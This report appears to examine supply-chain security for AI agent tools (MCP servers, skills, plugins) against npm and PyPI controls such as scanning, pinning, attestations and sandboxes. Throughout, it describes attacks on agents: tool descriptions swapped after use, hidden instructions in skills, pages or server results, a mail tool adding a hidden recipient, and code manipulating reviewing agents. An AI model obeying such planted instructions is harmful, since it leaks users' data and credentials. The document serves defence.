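The study was small, the researchers recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and nobody risked any real data. Participants weren't trained tool reviewers. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse, because they are more likely to rely on descriptions. In the interviews, nine participants said they had stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses, and at least 14 said star ratings, verified icons and similar signs made them more trusting.

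### Who does the work on PyPI, and who pays

PyPI is a very large repository with a small staff. Fiedler is its only full-time safety and security engineer. Seth Larson works on the security of Python more broadly, and PyPI (2026) also mentions a support specialist.

PyPI's staff could not read everything. Developers published more than 3.9 million files and 130,000 new projects in 2025, according to PyPI. At 30 minutes each, the new projects would require 31 full-time reviewers. The files would require about 940, although many belong to the same release and would not need separate reviews. The staff investigate reports instead. Larson counted more than 2,800 malware reports, or about eight a day, in the year to PyCon US 2026, the Python community's main American conference.

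Outsiders do much of the searching for malicious packages on PyPI. PyPI has no commercial scanning contract, but volunteers and some companies continuously scan new uploads, Fiedler explains in Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*. When a reporter with a very good record flags a package, PyPI automatically blocks downloads of it until a person has examined it. One volunteer in Austria often flags malicious uploads within about half an hour.

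This arrangement depends on volunteers, who can stop whenever they like. Fiedler points out that volunteers choose their own tasks, whereas paid staff can take on the dull but important ones. Between December 2024 and April 2026, new projects on PyPI rose from about 8,000 to 24,000 a month and malware reports grew 2.5-fold, but PyPI still had one full-time safety engineer.

Repositories could share some of the work. Joongi Kim, whose company Lablup copies all of PyPI and scans it every month, has proposed signed records of who scanned a package and when. Other organisations could then avoid repeating a scan, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the scanner.

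Donors pay for much of PyPI's security work:

- **The first safety post:** PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024) credits Amazon Web Services and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, with making this post and a malware-reporting project possible.
- **Fiedler's and Larson's posts in 2026:** The money comes from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project. Its own funders are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the bank Citi, according to PyCon US's *Reviewing another year of security partnership between the PSF and Alpha-Omega* (2025).
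- **A security audit:** The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for an outside audit that PyPI completed in 2026. As Fiedler, in *The Python Package Index has Completed its Second Audit*, explains, it covered PyPI's own software, not the packages.
- **New tools:** Anthropic is giving the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, $1.5 million over two years. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* reports plans for tools that would automatically review every upload instead of waiting for reports.

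The last gift also supports grants, infrastructure and work on the Python language. Even if the foundation spent all of it on reviewers, it could employ five people for two years, assuming each cost $150,000 a year. Such funding is unpredictable. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's gift especially because the foundation had withdrawn its application for a US government science grant the previous October.

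### Reviewing only popular or powerful tools

A small team could review the most popular tools first. Holzbauer and colleagues found that only 755 of the 62,219 skills on Skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs. One person spending 30 minutes on each could read them all in less than ten weeks, and then concentrate on updates.

Reviewing only the most popular tools would leave many users exposed, since more than half of ClawHub's downloads in June went to skills outside the most popular tenth. It also wouldn't protect a new tool's first users, who install it before it becomes popular, and attackers can fake popularity. Reviewers would also have to check every later change, because a tool can turn harmful after it has gained installs, as the copied Paperclip skills did.

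GitHub stars are a poor guide to which MCP servers have serious weaknesses. The median server in Kraishan's scan had one star, and 7,156 had none. Kraishan's scanner reported serious weaknesses in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% of all servers. Reviewing popular servers first would protect more people per hour of work, but would leave most of the weaknesses for later. These weaknesses are vulnerabilities, and backdoors could follow a different pattern.

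A popular tool can also depend on a library that few people watch. In 2025, attackers tricked four PyPI maintainers into logging in through a fake site, then used one of the accounts to publish a malicious version of num2words, which turns numbers into words. Transformers, a widely used AI library, depended on num2words without requiring a specific version. A reviewer who read only Transformers' own code would have missed the attack. Counting indirect downloads would have put num2words much higher on the list, since Larson puts the figure at more than 300,000 a day.

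Another option is to choose which tools to review by what they can do. In Pandey and colleagues' study, the 26% of skills with high or critical exposure included 93% of those that the scanner rated suspicious or malicious. If the same share of the official registry's releases had high or critical exposure, five people could review them, spending 30 minutes on each release, while reviewing every release would take 19 people. The 93% figure should be treated with caution because the same scanner rated both exposure and maliciousness.

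Reviewers could also pick out risky changes. Kraishan found 441 cases in which a server's remote address moved to a different host. At half an hour each, one person could check them all in less than six weeks of work, spread over the eleven months. The reviewer could ask the publisher to confirm the move, but could not inspect the code at the new address.

Selecting by power would still miss tools that do harm with very little access, such as money-radar with its referral links.

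## How npm and PyPI compare

npm and PyPI don't have people review each package before publication either. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, according to GitHub, which runs it. Reading each for 30 minutes would take about 2,600 full-time reviewers. npm's software scans every version, and people look only at what it flags. PyPI relies mostly on reports from outside researchers.

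npm and PyPI have no reviewers, but their operators have added other controls over many years. Most of these protect against someone taking over an honest developer's package, and few would stop a developer who was dishonest from the start.

### Versions that stay the same

npm never accepts the same version number twice, so a thief with a stolen login can't add malware to a release that people already trust. PyPI doesn't let publishers reuse a file name.

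In July 2026, PyPI also began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Publishers could previously add files to a release at any time. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that PyPI staff knew of no attacker who had exploited this, but saw no technical obstacle to doing so. The rule mainly affects projects that add files to an old release to support a new version of Python. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had done this for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

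A thief can still add files during the first 14 days, or publish malware under a new version number.

### Two-factor login

Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required everyone who publishes to use two-factor login, which means a password plus a second proof, such as a code from a phone or a physical security key. It had about 850,000 accounts when it began the change, and by mid-2024 more than 140,000 users had set up a second factor, according to PyPI. The remaining accounts cannot publish until their owners do the same, so an old leaked password is of little use to an attacker.

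A fake login page can trick a user into handing over a code as well as a password. Physical keys prevent this because they work only on the genuine site. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had a second factor that resists this attack.

npm is less strict. Under GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, announced in September 2025, publishers would have only three options: two-factor login, tokens that expire within seven days, or trusted publishing. But in July 2026, npm still accepted some tokens that bypass the second factor. Since June, it has also frozen high-impact accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. GitHub says this gives the owner time to react to a takeover.

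### Trusted publishing

Many developers don't upload releases by hand. An automated process, called a workflow, builds the package and sends it to the registry. The workflow used to need a long-lived token, which a thief could copy and use months later. Trusted publishing replaces it:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which source repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed proof of identity.
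3. The registry checks the proof and accepts the upload with a credential that soon expires.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. More than 50,000 PyPI projects use it, and it accounted for over 20% of PyPI file uploads in 2025. On npm, the strongest protections remain optional and unevenly adopted, according to InfoQ (2026).

Trusted publishing doesn't help if an attacker controls the workflow. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, examined npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found that attackers had published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers.

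npm's answer is staged publishing, which became generally available in May 2026. The workflow uploads the package to a queue, and a maintainer has to approve it with a second factor before anyone can install it. Maintainers can also restrict a workflow to the queue, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). This puts a person back into each release, but the person belongs to the project, so it is no obstacle to a dishonest maintainer.

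### Provenance attestations

Provenance attestations can expose a thief who uploads a release from another computer, because the attestation may then be missing or name the wrong source.

Adoption figures vary widely because researchers count different packages. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) counted the latest release of every package on npm, PyPI and the registries for Ruby and Rust, including abandoned packages. Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

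| What the share refers to | With an attestation | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, in each of four registries | 2.0% to 6.6% | Solarin and colleagues |
| PyPI uploads in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |

An attestation is only useful if someone checks it. The most thorough check is to rebuild the package from the named source and compare the result with the published file. Solarin and colleagues automated this for 34,005 packages. They could rebuild and match about 27% of npm packages without attestations and 53% of those with them. Most of the difference came from better build practices in projects that use attestations. On the same packages, the attestation data itself added only 1.5 percentage points. The most common cause of a mismatch was a different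 version of a build tool or library, which is not a sign of tampering.

A simpler check is to notice when an attestation disappears. pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, can be set to refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials. It caught 17, but the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding evidence of their own. The rule also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages, 14 of them because of one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

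### Scans, reports and quarantine

Controls on accounts and builds don't catch malware that a publisher uploads on purpose, so PyPI depends on reports to find it. Logged-in users can press a "Report project as malware" button, introduced in PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024), and trusted researchers can send reports automatically. In the system's first months, three of its 76 reporters each sent more than 200 reports.

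PyPI's staff previously had to choose between leaving a suspicious project online and deleting it, which is almost irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a third option, which lets staff hide a project from installers and prevent its owner from changing it while they investigate, then restore or delete it. Staff quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and restored only one. In the original design, quarantine covers the whole project, so if an attacker takes over a legitimate project, quarantining it also blocks new installations of the good versions.

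npm announced a stronger measure on 28 July 2026. It would scan each new version before anyone could install it, which GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says typically takes about five minutes. npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. Developers of legitimate security tools have to declare any functions that resemble malware.

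OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but criticises GitHub for not publishing its catch and false-alarm rates. It also argues that nobody could review hundreds of flagged packages by hand in five minutes. That objection is weaker, because five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, and a suspicious one can wait longer for a reviewer.

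### Lock files and waiting periods

A lock file records the exact version of every library a program uses, including indirect ones, with a hash of each file. The installer then rejects any file that doesn't match. This keeps out malicious updates, but not malware that was already there when the developer created the lock file. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers without hashes is not enough. Little direct evidence exists on how many people use lock files, although about half of LiteLLM's installations did not fetch the newest version during the attack on it.

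Waiting before installing a new release can also help. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, about twice as many as the check for missing evidence. These attacks had been noticed and well documented, so waiting would probably do less against obscure packages. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing updates, except for security fixes.

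npm has also changed what happens during installation. Version 12 of its installation program, released on 8 July, no longer runs a dependency's installation scripts unless the user has approved them, according to Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. Malware can still run later, when a program loads the package.

### Shai-Hulud

GitHub learned on 14 September 2025 of a worm on npm, a program that spreads by itself. Researchers call it Shai-Hulud. It worked as follows:

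1. Attackers took over a maintainer's account and added an installation script to a popular package.
2. When another developer installed the package, the script searched that developer's computer for credentials.
3. If it found an npm token, it published infected versions of the packages that the token could reach.
4. People who installed those packages spread the worm further.

GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended phishing-resistant two-factor login for all developer accounts, among other measures, in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

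The worm returned in November. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes a version that was harder to detect, collected more kinds of credentials and could destroy data. The worm also raised the last part of a package's version number, so that an infected release looked like a routine fix. More attacks followed in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What attackers infected | What the case showed |
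|---|---|---|
| May | 639 versions of packages in the @antv group, within an hour | One maintainer's account can be enough |
| 4 August | keyv and hundreds of other packages (the ChainDrop campaign) | Malicious releases can have valid attestations |
| Late August | Ten versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen | The same, for all ten versions |
| September | Four packages | Known malware can pass npm's new scan |

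ChainDrop began with a maintainer's GitHub account, not an npm token. The attackers added malicious files to the source repository and started a normal release. The attestations were valid because the packages did come from that repository. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) counts more than 430 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gives a total three times as high. The two billion installs are the packages' usual monthly total, not the number of infected downloads. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) also reports valid attestations in the late August case.

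The September case is a more serious failure of scanning. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the four packages contained exactly the same malware as the @antv attack, and that its hash had been public for months. OpenSourceMalware had expected the new scan to catch reused Shai-Hulud code, though it doubted the scan would catch more advanced attacks. Four misses are little evidence of the scan's overall catch rate, because the number of packages it blocked is unknown.

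### The controls side by side

The table compares the controls on npm and PyPI with those on three agent tool repositories. Unless a cell gives another date, the entries describe the official MCP Registry and ClawHub in November 2026 and Skills.sh in 2026.

| Control | npm | PyPI | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every release | No | No | No | No | No |
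| Malware scan before installation is possible | Yes, announced July 2026 | No, outsiders scan after upload | No | Yes, every release | No, audits can only hide a skill from search |
| Fixed versions | Version numbers used only once | No new files after 14 days (since July 2026) | Stores links, not the tools | Stores and checks each release's files | Users get the current files from GitHub |
| Login needed to publish | Two-factor, but some tokens bypass it (July 2026) | Two-factor (since January 2024) | GitHub account or proof of a web domain | ClawHub account | Account at the source repository |
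| Trusted publishing | Optional (since July 2025) | Optional (since April 2023) | Not established | Not established | No upload step |
| Provenance attestations | Optional | Optional | Record does not prove a package's source | Not established | Files come from the source repository |
| Malware reports | Yes | Button (since March 2024) and automatic channel | Through GitHub | From signed-in users | Vercel acted on one within 12 hours (August 2026) |
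| Blocking after a report | Removal | Quarantine, sometimes automatic (since August 2024) | Record marked as deleted | Staff can hide a tool or block installation | Removal |
| Hashes for installation | Lock files | Lock files | Required for one package type | Not established | Not established |

The agent tool repositories trail npm and PyPI in some respects but not all. ClawHub scans releases before users can install them, which PyPI does not. The official MCP Registry also benefits from npm's and PyPI's controls when a tool's package is stored on either one. Skills.sh is the weakest at keeping versions fixed, since a change on GitHub reaches new users without passing through the index first.

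### What package controls miss in agent tools

Some of these controls work for agent tools without change. A hash, for example, protects a skill's prose just as well as it protects code. But scanners built to detect malicious programs can miss harmful instructions in prose. npm's new rule on installation scripts wouldn't catch them either, because the agent reads the instructions after installation, while working on a task.

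Remote servers are a harder case because they can change without a release. That leaves no new version for a registry to scan, no file for a lock file to reject and no release date from which to count three days. Ordinary programs have long depended on remote services that can change in the same way, but they usually treat the replies as data, whereas an agent's model may follow instructions in them.

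Tools also receive credentials as part of their normal operation, while a malicious package usually has to search for them. Two-factor login on a mailbox doesn't stop a malicious email tool, because the user has already logged in and granted it access.

The last difference is that agents can choose tools themselves. Holzbauer and colleagues note that an agent might find a new skill while reading Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Package controls often leave decisions to a developer, such as whether to update a lock file or approve an installation script. An agent with permission to change the project's settings could make those decisions itself, perhaps following instructions in a malicious skill.

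Companies can take such decisions away from the agent. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a package firewall that sits between coding agents and package registries. A company's administrators set the rules, which can include a waiting period and a check against known malware. The firewall covers package downloads. That coverage alone would not extend to a skill that an agent copied from a source repository, or to a remote server's replies.

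### An old problem or a new one

Holzbauer and colleagues treat malicious skills as the latest case of a recurring problem, already seen in phone apps, cloud software and packages. The known attacks largely support this. ClawHavoc's attackers imitated popular names and persuaded people to install malware, as attackers on npm and PyPI have done for years. postmark-mcp was itself an npm package, and a lock file pinned to a clean version would have kept out the malicious update. Storing and scanning each version might have caught the harmful change to the copied Paperclip skills.

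The comparison with npm and PyPI fits other cases less well, because fixed versions and attestations would not have stopped the productivity-suite server's delayed attack, AIR's replacement of a linked web page or the skill that secretly copied users' email.

The old remedies therefore apply to most known attacks on agent tools, though some help more than others. Two-factor login, trusted publishing and attestations mainly protect honest publishers from thieves, which is what npm needed against Shai-Hulud. ClawHavoc, postmark-mcp and the copied Paperclip skills came from accounts the attackers controlled from the start. Scanning, quick removal and stored copies of each version are more useful against such publishers.

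Account protection may become more important as agent tools gain users. One stolen account gave ChainDrop's attackers access to packages with hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. In March 2026, few skills on Skills.sh had enough installs to make stealing a publisher's account a worthwhile way to reach users.

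## Central review, signed code and restricted permissions compared

Central review protects users before a tool is available, signed code protects them when they install it, and restricted permissions protect them while it runs.

### The case for central review

One review can serve every user of a tool. If 10,000 people each spent 30 minutes reading an email tool's code before installing it, they would spend 5,000 hours on a job that one reviewer could do in 30 minutes. Most users would skip the review, and those who tried might do it badly. In Song and colleagues' study, participants found about as many malicious servers as they would have by guessing at random.

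A central reviewer can also see patterns that a single user can't. Someone who installed one skill from hightower6eu had no reason to know that the account had published hundreds more on the same day.

Central review would also make responsibility clearer. The official MCP Registry leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces, and each can assume that another has done it. If one body had to approve every release, users would know whom to warn about a malicious tool and whom to blame for approving it.

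A reviewer can remove malicious tools quickly, especially if it also controls the application that runs them. JetBrains makes code editors and runs a plugin marketplace, where some plugins worked as advertised but stole the keys that developers entered for paid AI services. JetBrains marked the plugins as broken, which disabled them on each user's machine the next time the editor started. This recall could not undo the theft of keys, and the marketplace had offered the plugins in the first place. The skill format has no such recall mechanism.

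### Three reviewed catalogues

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, comes closest to central review in the strict sense. Docker (2025) describes the process for the local servers that it builds for its MCP Catalog:

1. The catalogue records the exact commit (a saved snapshot of a project's code) from which Docker builds each server. Docker's system rejects an entry without one.
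2. Every night, a program looks for newer commits and proposes an update.
3. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, read the changes and report any risks. A critical finding blocks the update.
4. A person makes the final decision.

The code under review could contain instructions to the reviewing agents, so Docker gives the agents no passwords or direct internet access and doesn't let them alter the code. These restrictions limit what a manipulated agent could do, but the agent could still write a favourable report. The human decision at the end is therefore important, although Docker plans to drop it for most updates once it has tuned the system.

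By December 2025, Docker's review process had found no malicious code, only programming errors that affected security. This doesn't show whether it would catch a backdoor, because there may have been none to find. If 0.16% of tools were malicious, a catalogue of 300 would have a 62% chance of containing none. Docker could test the process by submitting harmless imitations of known backdoors and counting how many the reviewers caught.

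OpenAI runs a directory of plugins for ChatGPT and Codex. A plugin can combine skills with a connection to an MCP server. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, publishers must verify their identity and prove that they control the server's domain. Automated scans check the skills and tool definitions. If the plugin has a server, the publisher also supplies five tasks it should perform and three it should not, which the review team can use to test it. OpenAI refuses packages with hooks, which are commands that run automatically. One malicious skill used hooks to send data to outside servers.

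Such tests reveal little about hidden behaviour. postmark-mcp would probably have passed all eight, since it delivered every message as requested.

After publication, OpenAI fetches the server's tool definitions daily and compares them with the approved ones. If a definition has changed, users keep the old one until the new one passes automated checks. This would help against a server like productivity-suite, which replaced its tool descriptions after the third call. Even if the daily scan never saw the new descriptions, the model would still receive the approved ones.

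This control does not cover the server's code. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI keeps a copy of the definitions but not the code, and changes to the server take effect before a scan can detect them. Harmful instructions in a call's result could therefore reach the model without review.

Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists MCP servers for all Claude products. Anthropic reviews submissions for safety, security and compatibility, and continues to review them after listing. Anthropic says its checklist for developers covers a server's behaviour and the design of its functions. Skills and local servers can enter the directory only as part of a plugin.

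Anthropic opened a separate directory for Claude Code plugins in May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reports that all submissions are screened automatically and that plugins that pass a stricter human review earn a badge. Anthropic warns that even listed plugins may load software that nobody has verified. GitHub also runs a selective registry of MCP servers, and developers apply by email to be included.

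| Catalogue | Review of a new tool | Review of an update | What the review can't fix in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker MCP Catalog, local servers (December 2025) | Language models, then a person | The same | Services that the tool contacts |
| OpenAI's plugin directory (current rules) | Automated scans and a review team | New review for skills, automated checks for tool definitions | The remote server's code and results |
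| Anthropic's Connectors Directory (current rules) | Review against a published policy | Continuing reviews | The remote server's code and results |

### Objections and replies

Reviews cause delay. OpenAI gives no estimated times and refuses requests for a faster review. Anthropic has no fast track either, and its review times depend on the queue. If the waiting update fixes a security flaw, users stay exposed until a reviewer reaches it. A repository can reduce the harm from delays by reviewing security fixes first and keeping the old version available during review, unless the old version is itself the danger.

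The cost of central review depends on how much the repository lists. Reviewing each release in the official registry for half an hour would take about 19 full-time reviewers, but a selective catalogue needs far fewer. Anthropic doesn't charge developers for a listing, so it has to pay for the reviews itself. A company that profits from its agents has a reason to pay for them, but a community project with four members doesn't have the money.

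A reviewer also gains power over developers. Anthropic may refuse or remove any tool at any time for any reason, and OpenAI reserves a similar right. Both companies sell products that might compete with a tool under review. Even a fair reviewer can make unexplained mistakes. In the OpenAI forum thread *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer whose app had failed its test cases wrote that they all passed on a second try and that the server's logs had no record of OpenAI's tests. A reply mentioned changes to the moderation process and said a fix was on its way. One complaint doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

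Appeals and uniform rules help with this problem. OpenAI lets developers appeal, and Anthropic says that everyone goes through the same process. Developers can also bypass the directories, because ChatGPT and Claude both let people connect to unlisted servers. This limits the reviewer's power, but it also limits the protection, since an attacker can send victims to an unlisted server. Blocking unlisted servers would protect careless users better, but it would give the repository's operator much more control over everyone else.

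Another danger is false assurance. Anthropic warns that "Verification isn't a security audit", but someone who sees a "Verified" label in the directory may never read the warning. Most participants in Song and colleagues' study said such signs made them more trusting. Labels could instead state what the reviewer examined, in which version and on what date. This would help a company's security team, but would probably be less useful to someone in a hurry.

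If everyone relies on one reviewer, a single mistake or dishonest employee can expose everyone. Requiring two independent approvals would reduce this risk at roughly twice the cost. The present arrangement isn't necessarily more robust, because ten marketplaces can copy the same record without any of them checking it. Pinning also helps, because an attacker who breaks into the directory can't replace the files of a version that users have already pinned.

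### Pinning by hash

SHA-256 is a common method of computing hashes. The SHA-256 hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the hash begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

To pin an email tool, a reviewer approves its files and records their hash. The user's installer later downloads the files, computes their hash and compares it with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, the installer must stop.

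Git, the program that most projects use to track their code, lets developers attach a tag such as "v1.0" to a commit. A tag is a weaker reference than a commit hash because, as Docker points out, someone can delete the tag and create it again for another commit. A hash is calculated from the commit's content, so changing the content produces a different hash. In its example, Docker pins a server from AWS to a commit whose hash begins 7bace1f8.

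Pinning a tool to an approved version also keeps any flaws in that version. A user who never changes the pinned version never gets a security fix, which is why Docker checks for updates every night. Each change of version needs a new review.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned commit but never verified that the files they received came from it. Someone who controlled the plugin's source repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names to make the agent install different code. The agent would still appear to respect the pin, and the user would not have to click anything.

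The attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who stole a maintainer's login, or the new owner of an old project. The marketplace could have reviewed the plugin properly and recorded the correct hash.

The repair is small. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent has to check which commit is actually on the disk and stop if it isn't the pinned one. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

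| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Anthropic's release notes didn't mention the fix, according to Digital Matters. Companies that use such notes to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to install it quickly. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to this kind of change.

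AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents, but probably far fewer were at practical risk. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub already prevents it. This implies that the danger to Claude Code, Codex and Copilot came mainly from plugins hosted elsewhere. The restriction would not have protected Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw.

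AIR is right that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agents didn't compare the commit they received with the one they requested. The hashing worked, and this comparison would have detected the substitution.

### Recording changes and asking again

A user can't pin a remote server's code, but the application can still notice some changes. Kraishan proposes that the official MCP Registry do three things:

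- **Record tool definitions:** The registry would store each version's definitions, so that anyone could compare the current text with earlier ones.
- **Require new consent:** If a server moved to another host, applications would have to ask users before following it.
- **Publish the differences:** Applications could read a list of changes between versions and show it to the user.

Until the registry does this, applications could record a server's host and a package's hash on first use, then warn the user if either changes.

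Existing directories do some of this. OpenAI stores tool definitions and requires a new plugin, with a full review, if a server moves to another host. When a provider changes the address in Anthropic's directory, existing connections keep the old one. To switch, users have to remove the connector, add it again and log in.

Asking users about every change would overwhelm them. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes in the registry's history, of which only 441 were moves to another host. An application that asked about every change would interrupt users about 38 times as often as one that asked only about moves. Some participants in Song and colleagues' study had stopped reading warnings closely, so users are likely to give better answers if they are asked less often.

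The user still has to judge whether a move is legitimate, often with only two web addresses to compare. Many harmful changes would cause no warning. The line added to postmark-mcp changed the code but not the function's inputs, so a comparison of tool definitions could have looked normal. The package hash would have changed, but it also changes with every legitimate update.

### Waiting before an update

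Waiting one day before each update would have kept out the compromised versions of LiteLLM, but blocking the copied Paperclip skills would have required a wait of more than three weeks.

Waiting before installing a new package can still help even if everyone does it, because researchers who scan new packages on PyPI can find problems before anyone installs them. The same wait gives less protection in a repository with less outside scanning, where discovery depends more on people who install early.

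Delaying updates does the most harm when an update fixes a security flaw. Suppose an email server has a flaw that lets strangers read messages, and its developer releases a fix. Attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw, and a user who waits three days to update remains exposed during that time. A 30-day wait would have been long enough in the case of the Paperclip skills, but it would also leave known flaws open for a month.

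GitHub's Dependabot exempts security fixes from its three-day wait. Such an exemption is safe only if someone other than the publisher confirms that the release is a security fix. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the publisher's account could label malware as a security fix and get it to users immediately.

### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox limits what a tool can reach on the user's computer, and narrow permissions limit what it can do in the user's online accounts. An email tool could run in a sandbox that blocks access to the user's documents and allows connections only to the mail provider, with a login that can send messages but not read them. These limits work even if nobody recognises the tool as malicious. In such a sandbox, the Paperclip malware would have found very few passwords or keys.

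Skills are harder to isolate than MCP servers because a skill that contains only prose has no program to sandbox. The limits therefore have to apply to the agent while it uses the skill.

Agent developers have been adding finer controls. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users have been able to choose since June 2026 whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August release with per-session limits, boundaries between plugins, and permissions that apply to a single conversation turn.

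postmark-mcp shows where such controls stop. The tool needed permission to send email, and the hidden copy went out through Postmark along with the genuine message. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let both through. Asking the user to approve each message would not have helped either.

A more specific permission could have worked. The mail service, or a program between it and the tool, could have accepted only recipients the user had approved. This check has to be outside the tool because the user can't trust the tool's code. It would inconvenience anyone who often writes to new people.

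Sandboxes can also have flaws. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found that malicious projects could make six coding assistants reach outside their permitted folders. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, and there was no evidence that attackers had exploited it.

### Five cases

Each measure works against only some kinds of harmful tool. In the table, "review" means a competent safety review of every release before installation, and "change records" means Kraishan's proposals.

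| Measure | Malicious from the start | Malicious update | Changed remote content | Stolen publisher account | Honest but overpowered tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central review | Can catch it | Can catch it | Mostly no | Can catch the bad release | Can demand narrower access |
| Pinning by hash | No | Yes, until the user updates | No | Yes, until the user updates | No |
| Signatures and attestations | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
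| Change records and new consent | No | Only visible changes | Only new hosts or definitions | Only visible changes | No |
| Waiting period | Only if others find it first | Only if others find it first | No | Often, if someone reacts quickly | No |
| Sandbox and narrow permissions | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Yes, beyond what the task needs |

Skills like those in ClawHavoc were malicious from the start, so pinning would only have guaranteed that users got the exact malicious version, and an accurate signature would not have helped either. A reviewer could have questioned why the skills required an unrelated program. A sandbox around the agent would have protected users only if that program also ran inside it, but ClawHavoc's instructions could lead people to install it themselves, outside the sandbox.

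Pinning postmark-mcp to a clean version would have kept out the malicious update that added a hidden recipient to emails, but only until the user needed a newer version. A review like Docker's, which compares the old and new versions, would then have had a good chance of finding the added line.

AIR's brand-landingpage skill stayed the same while the web page it relied on changed. Red Hat (2026) points out that what an MCP server returns can also change without a commit or review. Permissions are the main protection left against such changes. An agent not allowed to run downloaded programs could have read AIR's replacement page without running the script.

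**Stolen publisher account.** Attestations can expose some thieves, but the attestations in the ChainDrop attack were valid. Pinning protects existing users whether or not an attestation exposes the thief. Waiting is more promising here than against a dishonest publisher because the real owner may notice the release and report it, but abandoned projects have no such owner. AIR says that hijackers could use source repositories to take over 925 skills already in use on 134,000 agents. Holzbauer and colleagues found only 121 exposed skills, though the two studies may have searched different collections and used different tests.

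An honest tool can still have too much access. The GitHub MCP server, for example, can be given access to all of a user's code repositories when a task concerns only one. A scanner for malicious tools should pass it, and hashes and signatures would confirm that it is genuine. The user or the agent's developer can limit it to read-only access to the relevant repository. A reviewer can make limited access the default for everyone by rejecting tools that request more than they need. For honest developers who leave servers exposed, Kraishan similarly suggests templates that, by default, accept connections only from the user's own machine and require a login unless it is deliberately switched off.
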